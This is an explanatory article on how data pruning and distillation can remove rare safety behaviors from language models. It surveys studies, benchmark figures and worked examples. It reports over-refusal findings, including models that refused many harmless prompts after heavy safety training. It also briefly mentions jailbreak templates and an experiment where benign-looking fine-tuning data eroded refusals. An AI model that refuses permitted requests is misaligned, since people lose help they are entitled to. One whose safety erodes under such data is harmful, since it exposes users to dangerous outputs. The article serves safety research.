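# How to tell whether a pruned training set lost rare but important safety behaviors

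## Pruned data, distilled models and rare safety behaviors

Data pruning means training a model on a chosen part of a dataset and discarding the rest. Researchers also call it data selection, subsetting or coreset selection. Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually larger model (the teacher). Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use both methods because they save money and often barely change scores on standard tests.

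A safety behavior is something a model should reliably do in a risky situation, such as refusing to help with a weapon, warning about a dangerous mix of medicines or directing a person in crisis to support. Some of these behaviors may depend on a few dozen examples in a training set of millions. If pruning removes those examples, or if the teacher model's outputs never contained them, the new model may lack the behavior while its average score hardly changes. Researchers disagree about how likely this is and how best to detect it.

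### How a language model acquires safety behaviors

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict how passages continue, using a very large collection of text, much of it web pages. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. Most deliberate safety teaching happens at this stage, through demonstrations and preference pairs.

A demonstration is a prompt together with an answer for the model to imitate. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how NVIDIA made its demonstrations. It collected unsafe prompts from public datasets and generated suitable refusals. For prompts about self-harm, it used templates that steer the answer towards suicide-prevention helplines, and a classifier then filtered the answers for safety. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a later model, for which NVIDIA assigned each prompt a response mode: helpline information,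 a refusal with a brief explanation, or an answer to only the harmless part of the request. Safety data therefore covers several different behaviors, and a training set may contain many examples of one and very few of another.

Each example in preference data has two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. NVIDIA marked safe answers as better than unsafe ones for harmful prompts, and helpful answers as better than refusals for harmless prompts. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, and developers train against it because a model that refuses everything is safe but useless. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), on multilingual safety training, describes one way it arises. If the training data lacks short harmless requests, nearly all the short task requests in the safety data are paired with refusals, and a model could learn to refuse anything phrased that way.

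Safety examples are a small part of the training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a family of models whose developers publish their training data. Of the 2.27 million fine-tuning prompts for the smaller reasoning model, about 90,000, or 4%, come from safety datasets. The preference data has about 11,900 safety prompts out of 200,000, roughly 6%. The 90,000 fine-tuning prompts have to cover every kind of harm, every style of attack, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

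A model can also learn these behaviors before fine-tuning. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) moves some of the teaching to an earlier stage, then fine-tunes on a 10,000-record mix with no safety prompts to test whether the behavior survives. Deleting an example from the fine-tuning set therefore does not prove that the model has lost what the example taught.

### Why developers discard data and borrow answers

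The most obvious reason to prune training data is to save time and resources. *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025) notes that adding tasks and data may improve a model but takes a lot of both. Another reason is quality, since large collections contain repetition and errors, and a good subset can do as well as the whole. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), training on a selected 10% of the data matched or beat training on all of it across several benchmarks. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) adds two more aims: keeping test questions out of the training set, and reducing bias and toxicity, which makes some pruning a safety measure itself.

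With distillation, developers don't have to pay people to write answers. The Olmo 3 developers took the answers to their safety and chat prompts from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and many of their mathematical solutions from another, QwQ-32B. A student model trained this way learns from the teacher's answers to whatever the developer thought to ask. The Olmo 3 evaluation includes OpenThinker3 7B, whose developers used supervised fine-tuning alone. It scored 94.5 on a mathematics test where Olmo 3's 7B model scored 95.1, and 32 on safety where Olmo 3 scored 71. The two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate a cause, but it shows that models with similar mathematics scores can differ widely on safety.

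Data pruning removes training examples, whereas weight pruning removes parameters from a model after training. Weight pruning can increase refusals. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), removing parameters raised the refusal rate on one test set from 55.7% to 93.2%. That result has no bearing on the effects of data pruning.

### How developers choose the subset

Albalak and colleagues break every selection method into two parts. A utility function gives each example a number, and a selection mechanism turns that number into a decision to keep, drop or repeat the example. Developers often chain several methods, so an example has to pass all of them. How a method might affect rare safety examples depends mostly on what its number measures.

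Quality scores often come from another language model. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) lists two well-known methods: AlpaGasus has a model grade each example, and DEITA uses one scorer for quality and another for complexity. Such scores may rank a two-sentence refusal below a long worked solution. Cruder filters remove examples that contain certain phrases. Lee, Cho and Yoo (2023), in *Instruction Tuning with Human Curriculum*, had ChatGPT write questions and answers on school and university subjects, then deleted refusals containing strings such as "As an AI". String matching removed only 1–2% of the samples, while a separate relevance filter removed 40–50%. A refusal to answer a textbook question is probably just a failure to answer, so the rule made sense there, but on general chat data it would delete safety demonstrations. *How I Aligned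 Your Model* deliberately applied a similar rule to an open dataset, removing every reply that opened with a refusal, and supplied its own safety data.

Difficulty scores favor examples a model finds hard. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) tested five such scores in *Rethinking Data Selection*. One is perplexity, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Others measure how confident the model is in the answer, or how much that confidence varies during training. A refusal in stock wording is easy to predict, so a method that keeps only hard examples could discard it early.

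Near-duplicate removal drops examples that closely resemble others in wording or in their embeddings (the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text). Safety data can be very repetitive. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026), the safe answers to all the harmful prompts come from eight fixed templates. A filter that compared only answers would keep just eight examples, however many harms the prompts covered.

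Coverage methods try to keep examples of every kind in the dataset. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia and colleagues group the data into as many clusters as the number of examples they want to keep, then pick one at random from each. They measure coverage by comparing how the full dataset and the subset are distributed across clusters. Subsets that matched the full dataset more closely tended to give higher accuracy after training, with rank correlations between divergence and accuracy of −0.71 to −0.90. A rare behavior can still lose most of its examples. Keeping 10% of 50,000 examples means 5,000 clusters averaging ten examples each, so if twenty crisis conversations make up two of those clusters, only two are kept. The paper also tested the trained models only on multiple-choice questions, reasoning and programming, not on safety.

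Narrow coverage might also matter within the safety data. In *DataRx* (2026), adding more safety examples to a fine-tuning set sometimes increased the rate of harmful answers. A tentative explanation is that the chosen examples covered too few kinds of risk and the model overfitted to those.

Other methods keep examples that resemble a set of validation tasks or help with them. If those tasks include nothing about safety, the selection criterion doesn't favor safety examples.

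Random selection gives every example the same chance of being kept, so it preserves proportions on average. Pandia and colleagues found it hard to beat on single-subject datasets but less dependable on a varied mixture. It can also eliminate a behavior that has few examples. If a developer keeps 10% of the data at random, a behavior with twenty examples will have two left on average, and the chance of losing all twenty is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12%.

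All of this concerns which examples are removed. How much the model's behavior changes as a result has to be tested, and a handful of remaining examples may be enough to preserve a behavior.

### Three meanings of "rare"

"Rare" can mean different things when applied to safety behaviors, and a test that suits one meaning may be useless for another.

A behavior can be rare in the sense that few training examples teach it, which is the sense most directly relevant to pruning. The test compares two models trained by the same recipe, a full-data model trained on the whole dataset and a pruned-data model trained on the subset, using prompts that call for the behavior. If the pruned-data model shows the behavior less often than the full-data model, that is a regression. However, a gap between one model of each kind might come from the training seed, the random starting point of a training run,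 rather than from the missing examples, because a new seed gives a different model from the same data. Training several models of each kind helps to separate the two causes.

A situation can also be rare in use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts to help the chatbot recognize distress and guide people towards care. According to heise's *ChatGPT*, a news report on this work, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of problems such as psychosis or mania. About nine out of ten random samples of 1,000 messages would then contain no such message, so a developer has to write or collect prompts specifically for the situation. Single messages may not be enough, since OpenAI notes elsewhere that the signals can be spread across a conversation.

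Finally, a model can give a bad answer to a given prompt only rarely. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) treats the resulting variation between answers to the same question as a separate source of error. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to some prompt once in 1,000 attempts. A test that asked twenty times would miss it about 98% of the time, but if users sent the prompt a million times, they would get about a thousand dangerous answers. Detecting such a behavior takes a great many samples from the same prompt, or a way to estimate its probability without waiting for it to occur.

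Requests that are rare in the training data can still be very common in use, such as requests in a particular language once a product launches where people speak it.

### How an average can hide a loss

In most safety tests, a model is sent a list of prompts and a judge, which can be a person or a model, labels the responses. One of the judges in *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of mental health AI, is GPT-4o, which is given the exchange and told to decide whether the response is safe. A developer can use the labels to calculate the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts or attacks that get a harmful answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) measures this rate on 2,500 prompts from two datasets, and separately measures over-refusal on harmless prompts, some of which contain alarming words.

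A slice is a defined subset of the test prompts, such as one category of harm in one language. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts, including a slice of 20 about self-harm that a model should refuse. The model trained on the full data refuses 95% of those 20, and the model trained on the pruned data refuses 50%. On the other 980 prompts, both models respond correctly 95% of the time.

| | Full-data model | Pruned-data model |
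|---|---|---|
| Correct in the slice (20 prompts) | 19 | 10 |
| Correct elsewhere (980 prompts) | 931 | 931 |
| Correct overall (1,000 prompts) | 950 | 941 |
| Overall score | 95.0% | 94.1% |

The model lost nearly half of its refusals in the slice, and the overall score dropped by 0.9 points. Whether anyone would notice that drop depends on the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in a comparison. For two models answering the same questions, Wang's rule of thumb puts the standard error of the difference at about the square root of p(1 − p)/N, where p is the accuracy and N is the number of questions. With p = 0.95 and N = 1,000, that is 0.7 points, or about 1.0 if the models answer different questions of the same kind. People usually treat a difference as real only if it is at least about twice the standard error, so they would dismiss a drop of 0.9 points as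 noise.

Wang's rule assumes that the two models also disagree on other prompts, as separately trained models generally do. The 931 in both columns is a net figure, because some answers got better and others got worse. If the two models had agreed on all 980 of those prompts, nine changes in the same direction would stand out in a question-by-question comparison. They would stand out within the slice anyway, because the gap there is 45 points and the standard error is about 12, even when calculated under the less favorable assumption that the models answered different questions.

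The average could also stay the same. If the pruned-data model stopped refusing nine harmless prompts elsewhere in the benchmark, the two totals would be equal.

Slices of this size are common. *FalseReject* (2025), a dataset for studying over-refusal, covers 44 safety categories and has a test set of about 1,100 prompts, or 25 per category if they are evenly spread. Reporting the worst-group score, the lowest score over all slices, alongside the average would show the 50%, but only if someone had defined that slice.

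## The case that a small, well-chosen training set keeps a model safe

A model may need only a few examples to learn a safety behavior. If so, a well-chosen subset will contain enough of them, and a model trained on it will refuse the same requests as a model trained on the full set, which an ordinary safety benchmark will confirm. A collapse like the one in the self-harm slice above would then be possible but unlikely.

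One possible reason, according to *DataRx*, is that fine-tuning mostly shapes how a model behaves and adds little to what it learned in pretraining, so a small set of good examples could be enough to change which requests it refuses. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found some support for this in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations to estimate how likely it is to refuse. In several models that often gave harmful answers, the estimate stayed high through most of the reasoning and dropped sharply just before the answer. If the model already recognizes the harm, training has to fix only the last step, and examples of common harms might protect against rare ones too.

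### Adding a few hundred safety examples

In an early study, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) picked 2,000 questions at random from a public collection of attempts to provoke a chatbot, rephrased them as instructions and had GPT-3.5 write safe answers. They then added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 general instructions and fine-tuned three small models. Without any safety examples, one model gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness scores began to fall with 100 added examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. With 2,000, the model refused more than half of 50 harmless prompts, such as a question about where to shoot a photo.

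The safety test sets had between 40 and 178 prompts each and contained no adversarial attacks. Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the models were more harmful for some categories of instruction than for others. One of their experiments suggests that a few examples may not generalize far. When they left the training examples as questions ("How do I break into a house?"), the models complied more often with harmful requests on the same topics that were phrased as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house").

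In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) arrived at a similar number for newer models. They combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates, wordings meant to get around a model's refusals. Larger models wrote the answers, a classifier removed the unsafe ones, and the researchers drew 1,000 of the rest at random. They added 100 harmless prompts to limit over-refusal. After training on this set, a 7-billion-parameter model's average attack success rate fell from 63.3% to 6.7%, while its mathematics and programming scores stayed about the same. In a separate test on the same model, 1,000 examples worked much better than 100.

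The content of the answers mattered as much as their number. The 6.7% attack success rate came from training on answers that DeepSeek-R1 wrote with a prompt to assess the risk and refuse at once. Training on 1,000 safe answers it wrote without that prompt left the rate at 38.0%. Many of those answers rejected the harmful request but discussed playing along with the persona or story around it, and they still passed the classifier. Training on 1,000 copies of a fixed refusal with no reasoning left the rate at 63.3%, no better than before training. A subset can therefore contain many safety examples and still do little to make the model safer.

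Zhang, Loye and colleagues also compared their 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 1,000 safety examples, with RealSafe-R1, trained on 15,000. RealSafe-R1 had a lower attack success rate, 3.3%, but refused 36% of harmless test prompts, while their model refused 6.7%. All the attack results come from 50 harmful questions, asked plainly and then under two automated attacks. Within each condition, one answer changes the success rate by two percentage points, and there are too few questions to divide into categories.

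How many safety examples a model needs also depends on the training method. In *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), ten safety examples were enough to keep a model's harmfulness score at 4.6 under one training objective. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same ten gave a score of 31.5, and it took at least 100 examples to reach comparable safety.

### Keeping a fraction of the safety data

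Studies that keep part of a large safety dataset are closer to data pruning, because they can compare the subset with the whole. Yin and colleagues started with 40,000 safety examples and kept the 700 (1.7%) for which the probe's estimate of refusal fell most between the reasoning and the answer, a method they call Cliff-as-a-Judge. The table gives attack success rates for two models, with 8 and 7 billion parameters, on two benchmarks.

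| Safety training | JailbreakBench, 8B | JailbreakBench, 7B | WildJailbreak, 8B | WildJailbreak, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| 700 examples | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| All 40,000 examples | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The 700 examples gave most of the benefit, and Yin and colleagues describe the result as comparable to full training, but the failure rates are two to six times as high as with all the data. JailbreakBench covers ten categories of harm. If the categories are equal in size, a rise from 2.5% to 5% could mean slightly weaker refusals everywhere or new failures on a quarter of the prompts in one category. The published averages don't show which happened. The comparison also doesn't include 700 randomly chosen examples, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the selection method.

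Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*, did include random choice. They worked with preference data, pooling 259,000 pairs from five safety datasets and keeping 30,000, or 11.6%. Their method represents each pair by the difference between a model's internal representations of the better and the worse answer:

z = h(prompt, better answer) − h(prompt, worse answer)

This vector gives the direction the pair would push the model. The method then builds a subset step by step, favoring pairs that increase the determinant of a matrix of similarities between the chosen pairs. The determinant works like a volume, so a pair that pushes in a new direction adds much more than a near-duplicate, which adds almost nothing.

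For a model with 3 billion parameters, the average attack success rate over four benchmarks was 25.4% before training. It fell to 2.3% after training on all the pairs, 3.4% after training on the selected 30,000, and 18.9% after training on 30,000 random pairs. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the rate was lower after training on the selected pairs (22.8%) than on the full data (25.6%). These are strong results for careful selection, though again they are averages with no breakdown by category of harm. Along the directions specific to each dataset, the method also gives less weight to pairs that are unusual for that dataset, because they may be noise. This could work against rare behaviors, since an unusual pair could be one of the few examples of such a behavior.

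In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the smallest training set relative to the datasets it was compared with. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into features people can often interpret, such as one for financial fraud. They chose 1,200 harmful prompts that together activated as many safety-related features as possible, and added 1,200 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. These 2,400 examples beat datasets of 19,000 to 262,000 examples on their score, which combines safety with willingness to answer harmless requests.

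On safety alone, the small set did worse than the 19,000 examples its harmful prompts came from. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters had an average unsafe rate of 9.7% when trained on the small set and 2.8% when trained on the 19,000. Even 2,400 random examples from the 19,000 gave 5.1%. The small set did better on over-refusal, with a rate of 15.9% against 40.4% for the 19,000. A developer might reasonably prefer that balance, but a higher combined score doesn't mean that every safety behavior survived. Li and colleagues say that such a small set may not cover some extreme scenarios well enough.

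They also found that a selection rule can improve one kind of safety and damage another. Without a correction for length, their method favored long prompts, many of them jailbreaks. The resulting model's unsafe rate on one set of jailbreak prompts was 16.9%, compared with 24.3% for random selection, but its unsafe rate on the HarmEval benchmark was 5.8%, compared with 1.7%. Correcting for length brought the HarmEval rate down to 0.6% and kept most of the gain on jailbreaks.

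Other experiments also point to considerable redundancy in safety data. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), training on 25% to 50% of the attack examples usually worked about as well as training on all of them, with some fluctuation under stronger attacks. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training on 75% of the preference data, sampled evenly across difficulty levels, matched or beat standard training with the full set on three safety benchmarks. The training schedule also differed, which may account for part of the result.

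Models that look equally safe after safety training may not stay equally safe after further fine-tuning. *LoX* (2025) describes models trained for safety on different amounts of data and then fine-tuned on mathematics problems. Afterwards, the attack success rate was 33% for the model trained on 22,500 safety examples and 15% for the one trained on 65,600. A benchmark run before the mathematics fine-tuning would not measure this difference.

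### Coverage, difficulty and random choice

Experiments by Pandia and colleagues suggest that when developers choose a small training subset, coverage of the full data matters more than the difficulty of the examples. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on between 1% and 75% of three multiple-choice datasets. Choosing examples at random often worked at least as well as choosing them by difficulty score.

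Random subsets also matched the full data most closely in every setting, while subsets chosen by difficulty score tended to come from a narrower part of it. Pandia and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when every cluster has the same share of the subset as of the full data. They found that coverage correlates with accuracy but leave open whether one causes the other.

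They then tried their one-example-per-cluster method on 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a mixture of many subjects. Training on the 5% it selected gave a score of 62.6 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 61.2 for random selection and 62.2 for the full data. The same 5% gave only 31.8 on a programming test, compared with 45.9 for the full data. A developer who looked only at MMLU would have concluded that the smaller set lost nothing.

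Good overall coverage is also weak evidence that a subset kept a very small group. Suppose 20 crisis conversations among 50,000 examples form their own cluster, and a subset drops all 20 while keeping the other clusters in proportion. The divergence rises by only about 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Random choice also looks weaker for safety data than for multiple-choice questions, given the 18.9% in *DOG-DPO*. *GR-SAP* (2026), which mixes safety examples into later fine-tuning, found that a 10% share was enough to preserve safety. However, it selects that share partly by difficulty. Difficult cases near the boundary between safe and unsafe make up less than a tenth of its safety data, so it balances them with easy ones where it has enough.

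### Subsets chosen for safety and subsets chosen for quality

A developer who prunes a general training set to save money or raise quality is doing something different from most of these experiments.

| Study | Training examples | How the researchers chose them | Goal of the choice | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | 100 to 2,000, added to 20,000 general ones | At random from provocative questions | Teach refusal | Small sets of 40 to 178 prompts |
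| Zhang, Loye and colleagues | 1,000, plus 100 harmless ones | At random from answers that passed a safety classifier | Teach refusal with reasoning | 50 harmful questions, with and without attacks |
| Yin and colleagues | 700 of 40,000 | Largest drop in estimated refusal | Repair refusal | JailbreakBench and WildJailbreak |
| Zhang, Nian and colleagues | 30,000 of 259,000 pairs | Variety of preference directions | Cover the range of safety preferences | Mainly four jailbreak benchmarks |
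| Li and colleagues | 2,400 | Coverage of safety features, plus harmless lookalikes | Balance safety and over-refusal | Four safety and five over-refusal benchmarks |
| Pandia and colleagues | 1% to 75% of each dataset | Difficulty, coverage or chance | General accuracy | None |

Every study in the table that tested safety also used training data meant to teach it, and the studies report their main results by benchmark, not by category of harm. The tests mostly measure whether a model produces harmful content. A model that no longer pointed suicidal people to help, and only refused to answer them, would usually still pass.

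Zhang, Nian and colleagues came closest to testing quality filtering. For comparison, they used DEITA's quality and complexity scores to select from the same pool of safety pairs, then trained a model with 8 billion parameters. On WildJailbreak, the attack success rate was 21.0% with DEITA's selection, 7.0% with random pairs and 3.5% with their own method. On XSTest's harmful prompts, the rate rose from 6.0% before this training to 31.5% with DEITA's selection. DEITA did about as well as random selection on the two smaller models, so the harm isn't universal. Still, a general quality score could pick a subset that taught safety badly, even though every pair in the pool was safety data.

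Results with other scorers also vary. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) used several reward models, which score answers by how much people would probably like them, to rank a medical dataset. Training on the 4,000 highest-scoring examples always gave a safer model than training on the 4,000 lowest. How safe the model was depended on which reward model did the scoring, and the only way to find out was to test the trained model. The general examples that survive a filter can also do damage. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on 100 harmless-looking examples, selected because they affect a model much as harmful ones do, raised the attack success rate above 70%, compared with 13% for a random 100 from the same data.

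When a model learns safe behavior from only a few examples, pruning can easily remove them. In the experiment by Bianchi and colleagues, 500 safety examples among 20,000 general ones are 2.4% of the training set, so a filter that discarded the lowest-scoring 10% could remove them all. Both sample answers in their paper include "as an AI language model", which is much like the phrase Lee and colleagues used to find and delete refusals. Standard capability tests would not reveal the loss. On BoolQ, a reading test, the model with no safety examples scored 77.16 and the model with 2,000 scored 77.09.

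## The case that pruning falls hardest on small and difficult groups

Most selection methods rank all the examples in a dataset on one scale and discard those on one side of a cutoff. If one kind of example tends to fall on the discarded side, pruning removes more of that kind than of others, and can remove it altogether if nearly all of its examples fall there. The average test score may hardly change. Researchers have studied this mostly in image classifiers, models that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Classes make convenient groups because every picture is labeled, so it is easy to count how many of each class remain.

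### One cutoff for a thousand classes

In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) compared ways of pruning ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and checked how evenly each method treated the classes. They divided the size of the smaller class by the size of the larger and averaged this over random pairs of classes, so 100% means that all classes are the same size. This figure fell as they pruned more data under every metric except random choice, whether they discarded the easiest images or the hardest.

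The imbalance arises because nearly all the images in some classes had low scores, while nearly all the images in others had high scores. Removing the lowest-scoring images therefore empties the low-scoring classes first, and removing the highest-scoring images empties the high-scoring classes first.

As a remedy, Sorscher and colleagues required each class to keep at least half the images it would have kept if they had pruned all classes equally. With 80% of the dataset kept overall, a class of 1,300 images had to keep at least 520. Accuracy was better with this floor, and training on 80% of ImageNet then gave almost the same average result as training on all of it. The correct class was among the model's top five guesses 90.7% of the time with their best-performing metric at that size, compared with 90.8% with the full data and 89.9% with a random 80%.

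That metric, called memorization, measures how much an example's presence in the training set raises the chance that a model labels it correctly. A high score means the model can't learn from the rest of the data what it learns from that example. A crisis conversation that resembles nothing else in the dataset fits this description, so a method that kept the examples with the highest scores would probably keep it. However, memorization takes a great deal of computation to measure, and substitutes that take less don't offer the same protection.

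### Whole classes deleted behind a good average

A class can shrink without the model getting much worse at it. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024), in *DRoP*, tested what happens to the weakest class. They pruned four standard image datasets and trained classifiers on the results, averaging over three training seeds. Besides random choice, they compared five methods:

- EL2N trains a network briefly and measures the distance between its predicted probabilities and the right answer.
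- GraNd measures how strongly an example would change the network's parameters.
- Forgetting counts how often the network learns an example and then gets it wrong again.
- Dynamic Uncertainty measures how much the probability of the correct class fluctuates during training.
- CoreSet picks images that together cover the network's embeddings.

Dynamic Uncertainty gave arguably the best average accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes of 500 training images each. An even 10% subset would have 50 images per class, but the one Dynamic Uncertainty chose had none from some classes, and its worst-class accuracy was very poor. On ImageNet, too, its average accuracy was strong but its worst-class accuracy was very poor.

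CIFAR-100 is balanced, so the deleted classes were not rare. They tended to be the ones that a network trained on the full data already classified poorly. A likely reason is that when a network gets an image wrong throughout training, the probability it gives to the correct class stays low and steady, and the method treats images with steady probabilities as uninformative.

Other methods did less damage, and the amount depended on how much data they removed. The table shows average and worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-100. Training on all the data gives 70.0% and 35.8%, respectively.

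| Method | 80% kept: average / worst | 50% kept: average / worst | 30% kept: average / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.2 / 33.0 | 64.8 / 30.1 | 59.1 / 24.7 |
| GraNd | 69.3 / 39.0 | 58.5 / 31.7 | 40.4 / 12.3 |
| Forgetting | 69.4 / 33.3 | 65.2 / 34.0 | 56.1 / 26.3 |
| Random with DRoP quotas | 68.0 / 40.3 | 63.7 / 45.3 | 57.2 / 34.3 |

When GraNd kept only 30% of the data, the worst class lost about two-thirds of its accuracy, but average accuracy also fell by 30 points, so the problem was easy to notice. Dynamic Uncertainty is more dangerous because its average looks good, which can hide losses in the worst class.

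The last row is the remedy that Vysogorets and colleagues propose. Their method gives each class a quota based on how badly a model trained on the full data does on it:

d_k = d × (1 − r_k) / Z

Here d is the share of the whole dataset to keep, d_k is the share of class k to keep, r_k is the model's accuracy on class k, and Z is the average error rate, weighted by class size. Suppose a dataset has two classes of equal size, the model gets 90% right on one and 60% on the other, and a developer wants to keep half the data. The error rates are 10% and 40%, so Z is 25%, and the developer keeps 20% of the easy class and 80% of the hard one. If the formula gives a share above 100% for a class, the developer keeps the whole class and fills the rest of the quota from the other classes. The developer chooses which examples to keep within each class at random.

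Keeping half of CIFAR-100 under these quotas raised worst-class accuracy to 45.3%, from 35.8% with the full dataset. Compared with a random half, the quotas raised worst-class accuracy by about 15 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points. A developer who compared only average accuracy would have wrongly chosen the random half.

Quotas explain only part of the improvement. Vysogorets and colleagues also kept the number of images per class that GraNd or Forgetting produced, but picked the images at random. This often gave better worst-class results than the original methods. Picking the hardest images within a class apparently hurt results even when the class kept a suitable share of images.

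### A worked example with two bell curves

Vysogorets and colleagues show why with a small model that anyone can check by hand. Two classes of points lie on a line. Class A clusters tightly around −1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Class B is more spread out, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The classifier picks a threshold t and assigns every point above it to class B. Its error rates are:

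error on A = Φ((−1 − t) / 0.5)

error on B = Φ(t − 1)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the two classes are the same size, a threshold of about −0.17 gives the lowest average error. A threshold of −1/3, where the two error rates are equal, gives the lowest worst-class error.

| Threshold | Error on A | Error on B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.17, best on average | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
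| −0.33, best for the worst class | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

The averages differ by about two-thirds of a percentage point, which a test with 1,000 examples could easily fail to detect. The error on class B differs by three percentage points, so choosing the threshold by its average makes the error on the harder class a third higher than it needs to be.

Training normally minimizes the average error on the data it is given, so the mix of classes determines the threshold. Vysogorets and colleagues prove that the two goals coincide when the class sizes are proportional to their standard deviations, which here means one point from A for every two from B. Someone halving a balanced dataset would therefore keep a random third of A and a random two-thirds of B.

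The developer could instead use a difficulty score to discard the most typical points, those within 0.5 of their class mean. This removes 68% of A and 38% of B, or about half of all the data. The remaining mix is almost exactly one to two, but the best threshold on the remaining data is still −0.17 because the points near the boundary determine the threshold, and the method removes none of them. The errors stay at 4.8% and 12.1%. Discarding 68% of A and 38% of B at random would have produced errors of about 8.9% and 9.2%.

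The number of surviving examples of each kind is not enough to predict what a model will learn from them. Two subsets can contain the same numbers of crisis and ordinary conversations, and models trained on them can still learn different boundaries between the two.

### Groups without labels

Class quotas need class labels, and instruction data for language models often has no label for "warns about mixing medicines". Image datasets have the same problem when their class labels don't distinguish the group that matters. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied this situation on ten datasets, eight of images and two of text. One is Waterbirds, in which 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. A model can do well on average by relying on the background, but it will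 then fail on a waterbird in a forest.

The experiments combined five scores with five ways of using them: keeping the highest-scoring examples, the lowest-scoring, those nearest the middle, a mixture of levels, or a random sample for comparison. Classes were kept balanced so that any effect would come from the groups within them. When Waterbirds was cut to 10% of its size, different combinations gave similar average accuracy but very different worst-group accuracy. Even with random selection, average accuracy stayed high while worst-group accuracy fell substantially as the Waterbirds subsets got smaller.

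The table gives worst-group accuracy on four of the datasets with 40% of the data kept. SelfSup groups embeddings from a pretrained network into clusters and scores each example by its distance from the nearest cluster center. The task in CelebA is to classify hair color in photographs of celebrities, in CivilComments to decide whether an online comment is toxic, and in MultiNLI to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

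| Dataset | Random | EL2N, hardest | EL2N, easiest | SelfSup, hardest | SelfSup, easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (images) | 58.2 | 74.6 | 30.2 | 50.9 | 37.1 |
| CelebA (images) | 58.9 | 38.3 | 79.0 | 41.7 | 78.9 |
| CivilComments (text) | 77.4 | 63.0 | 43.2 | 77.8 | 79.3 |
| MultiNLI (text) | 60.5 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 55.2 | 58.3 |

Some of the low figures in the full results come from models that also lost more than ten points of average accuracy, so a developer checking the average would have noticed a problem. Even so, the table doesn't give developers a rule they could apply without testing. Keeping the hardest examples by EL2N helped the worst group on Waterbirds but hurt it on the other three datasets. Keeping the easiest helped it on CelebA but hurt it on Waterbirds and both text datasets.

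Scores based on embeddings, such as SelfSup, were less likely than EL2N to make a dataset more skewed. EL2N depends on how a network learns, and examples that break the usual pattern, such as a waterbird on land, tend to get high scores, so keeping the easiest examples removes these exceptions first. SelfSup scores gave almost no information about which examples were exceptions on the more realistic datasets. Dharmasiri and colleagues measured the skew as the largest value of P(a|y)/P(a), which is how many times more common a feature a is within a class y than in the whole dataset. On UrbanCars-C, a dataset of cars and the objects that appear beside them, a random 10% had a skew of 1.92. Subsets chosen by EL2N ranged from 1.54 to 2.0, depending on which end of the ranking was kept, while those chosen by SelfSup stayed between 1.92 and 1.93. This is mildly reassuring because some selection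 methods for instruction data also use embeddings, but leaving the skew unchanged does not protect a group that was tiny to begin with.

A less skewed subset didn't always give a better model. In subsets smaller than about 10% of Waterbirds or 40% of CivilComments, choosing the hardest examples produced the least skew but still gave poor worst-group accuracy. To find out why, Dharmasiri and colleagues used the hidden group labels to build subsets with equal numbers from every group. Choosing the hardest examples within each group worked about as well as choosing at random, or worse. The examples scored as hardest are often mislabeled or very unusual, and in a small subset they crowd out the ordinary examples a model could learn the basics from. Leaving out the hardest 3% helped in several of the worst cases. Dharmasiri and colleagues suggest a check that needs no group labels: if a subset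 gives lower average accuracy than a random subset of the same size, it is probably too small for a method that favors hard examples.

### Discarding examples once or choosing again each round

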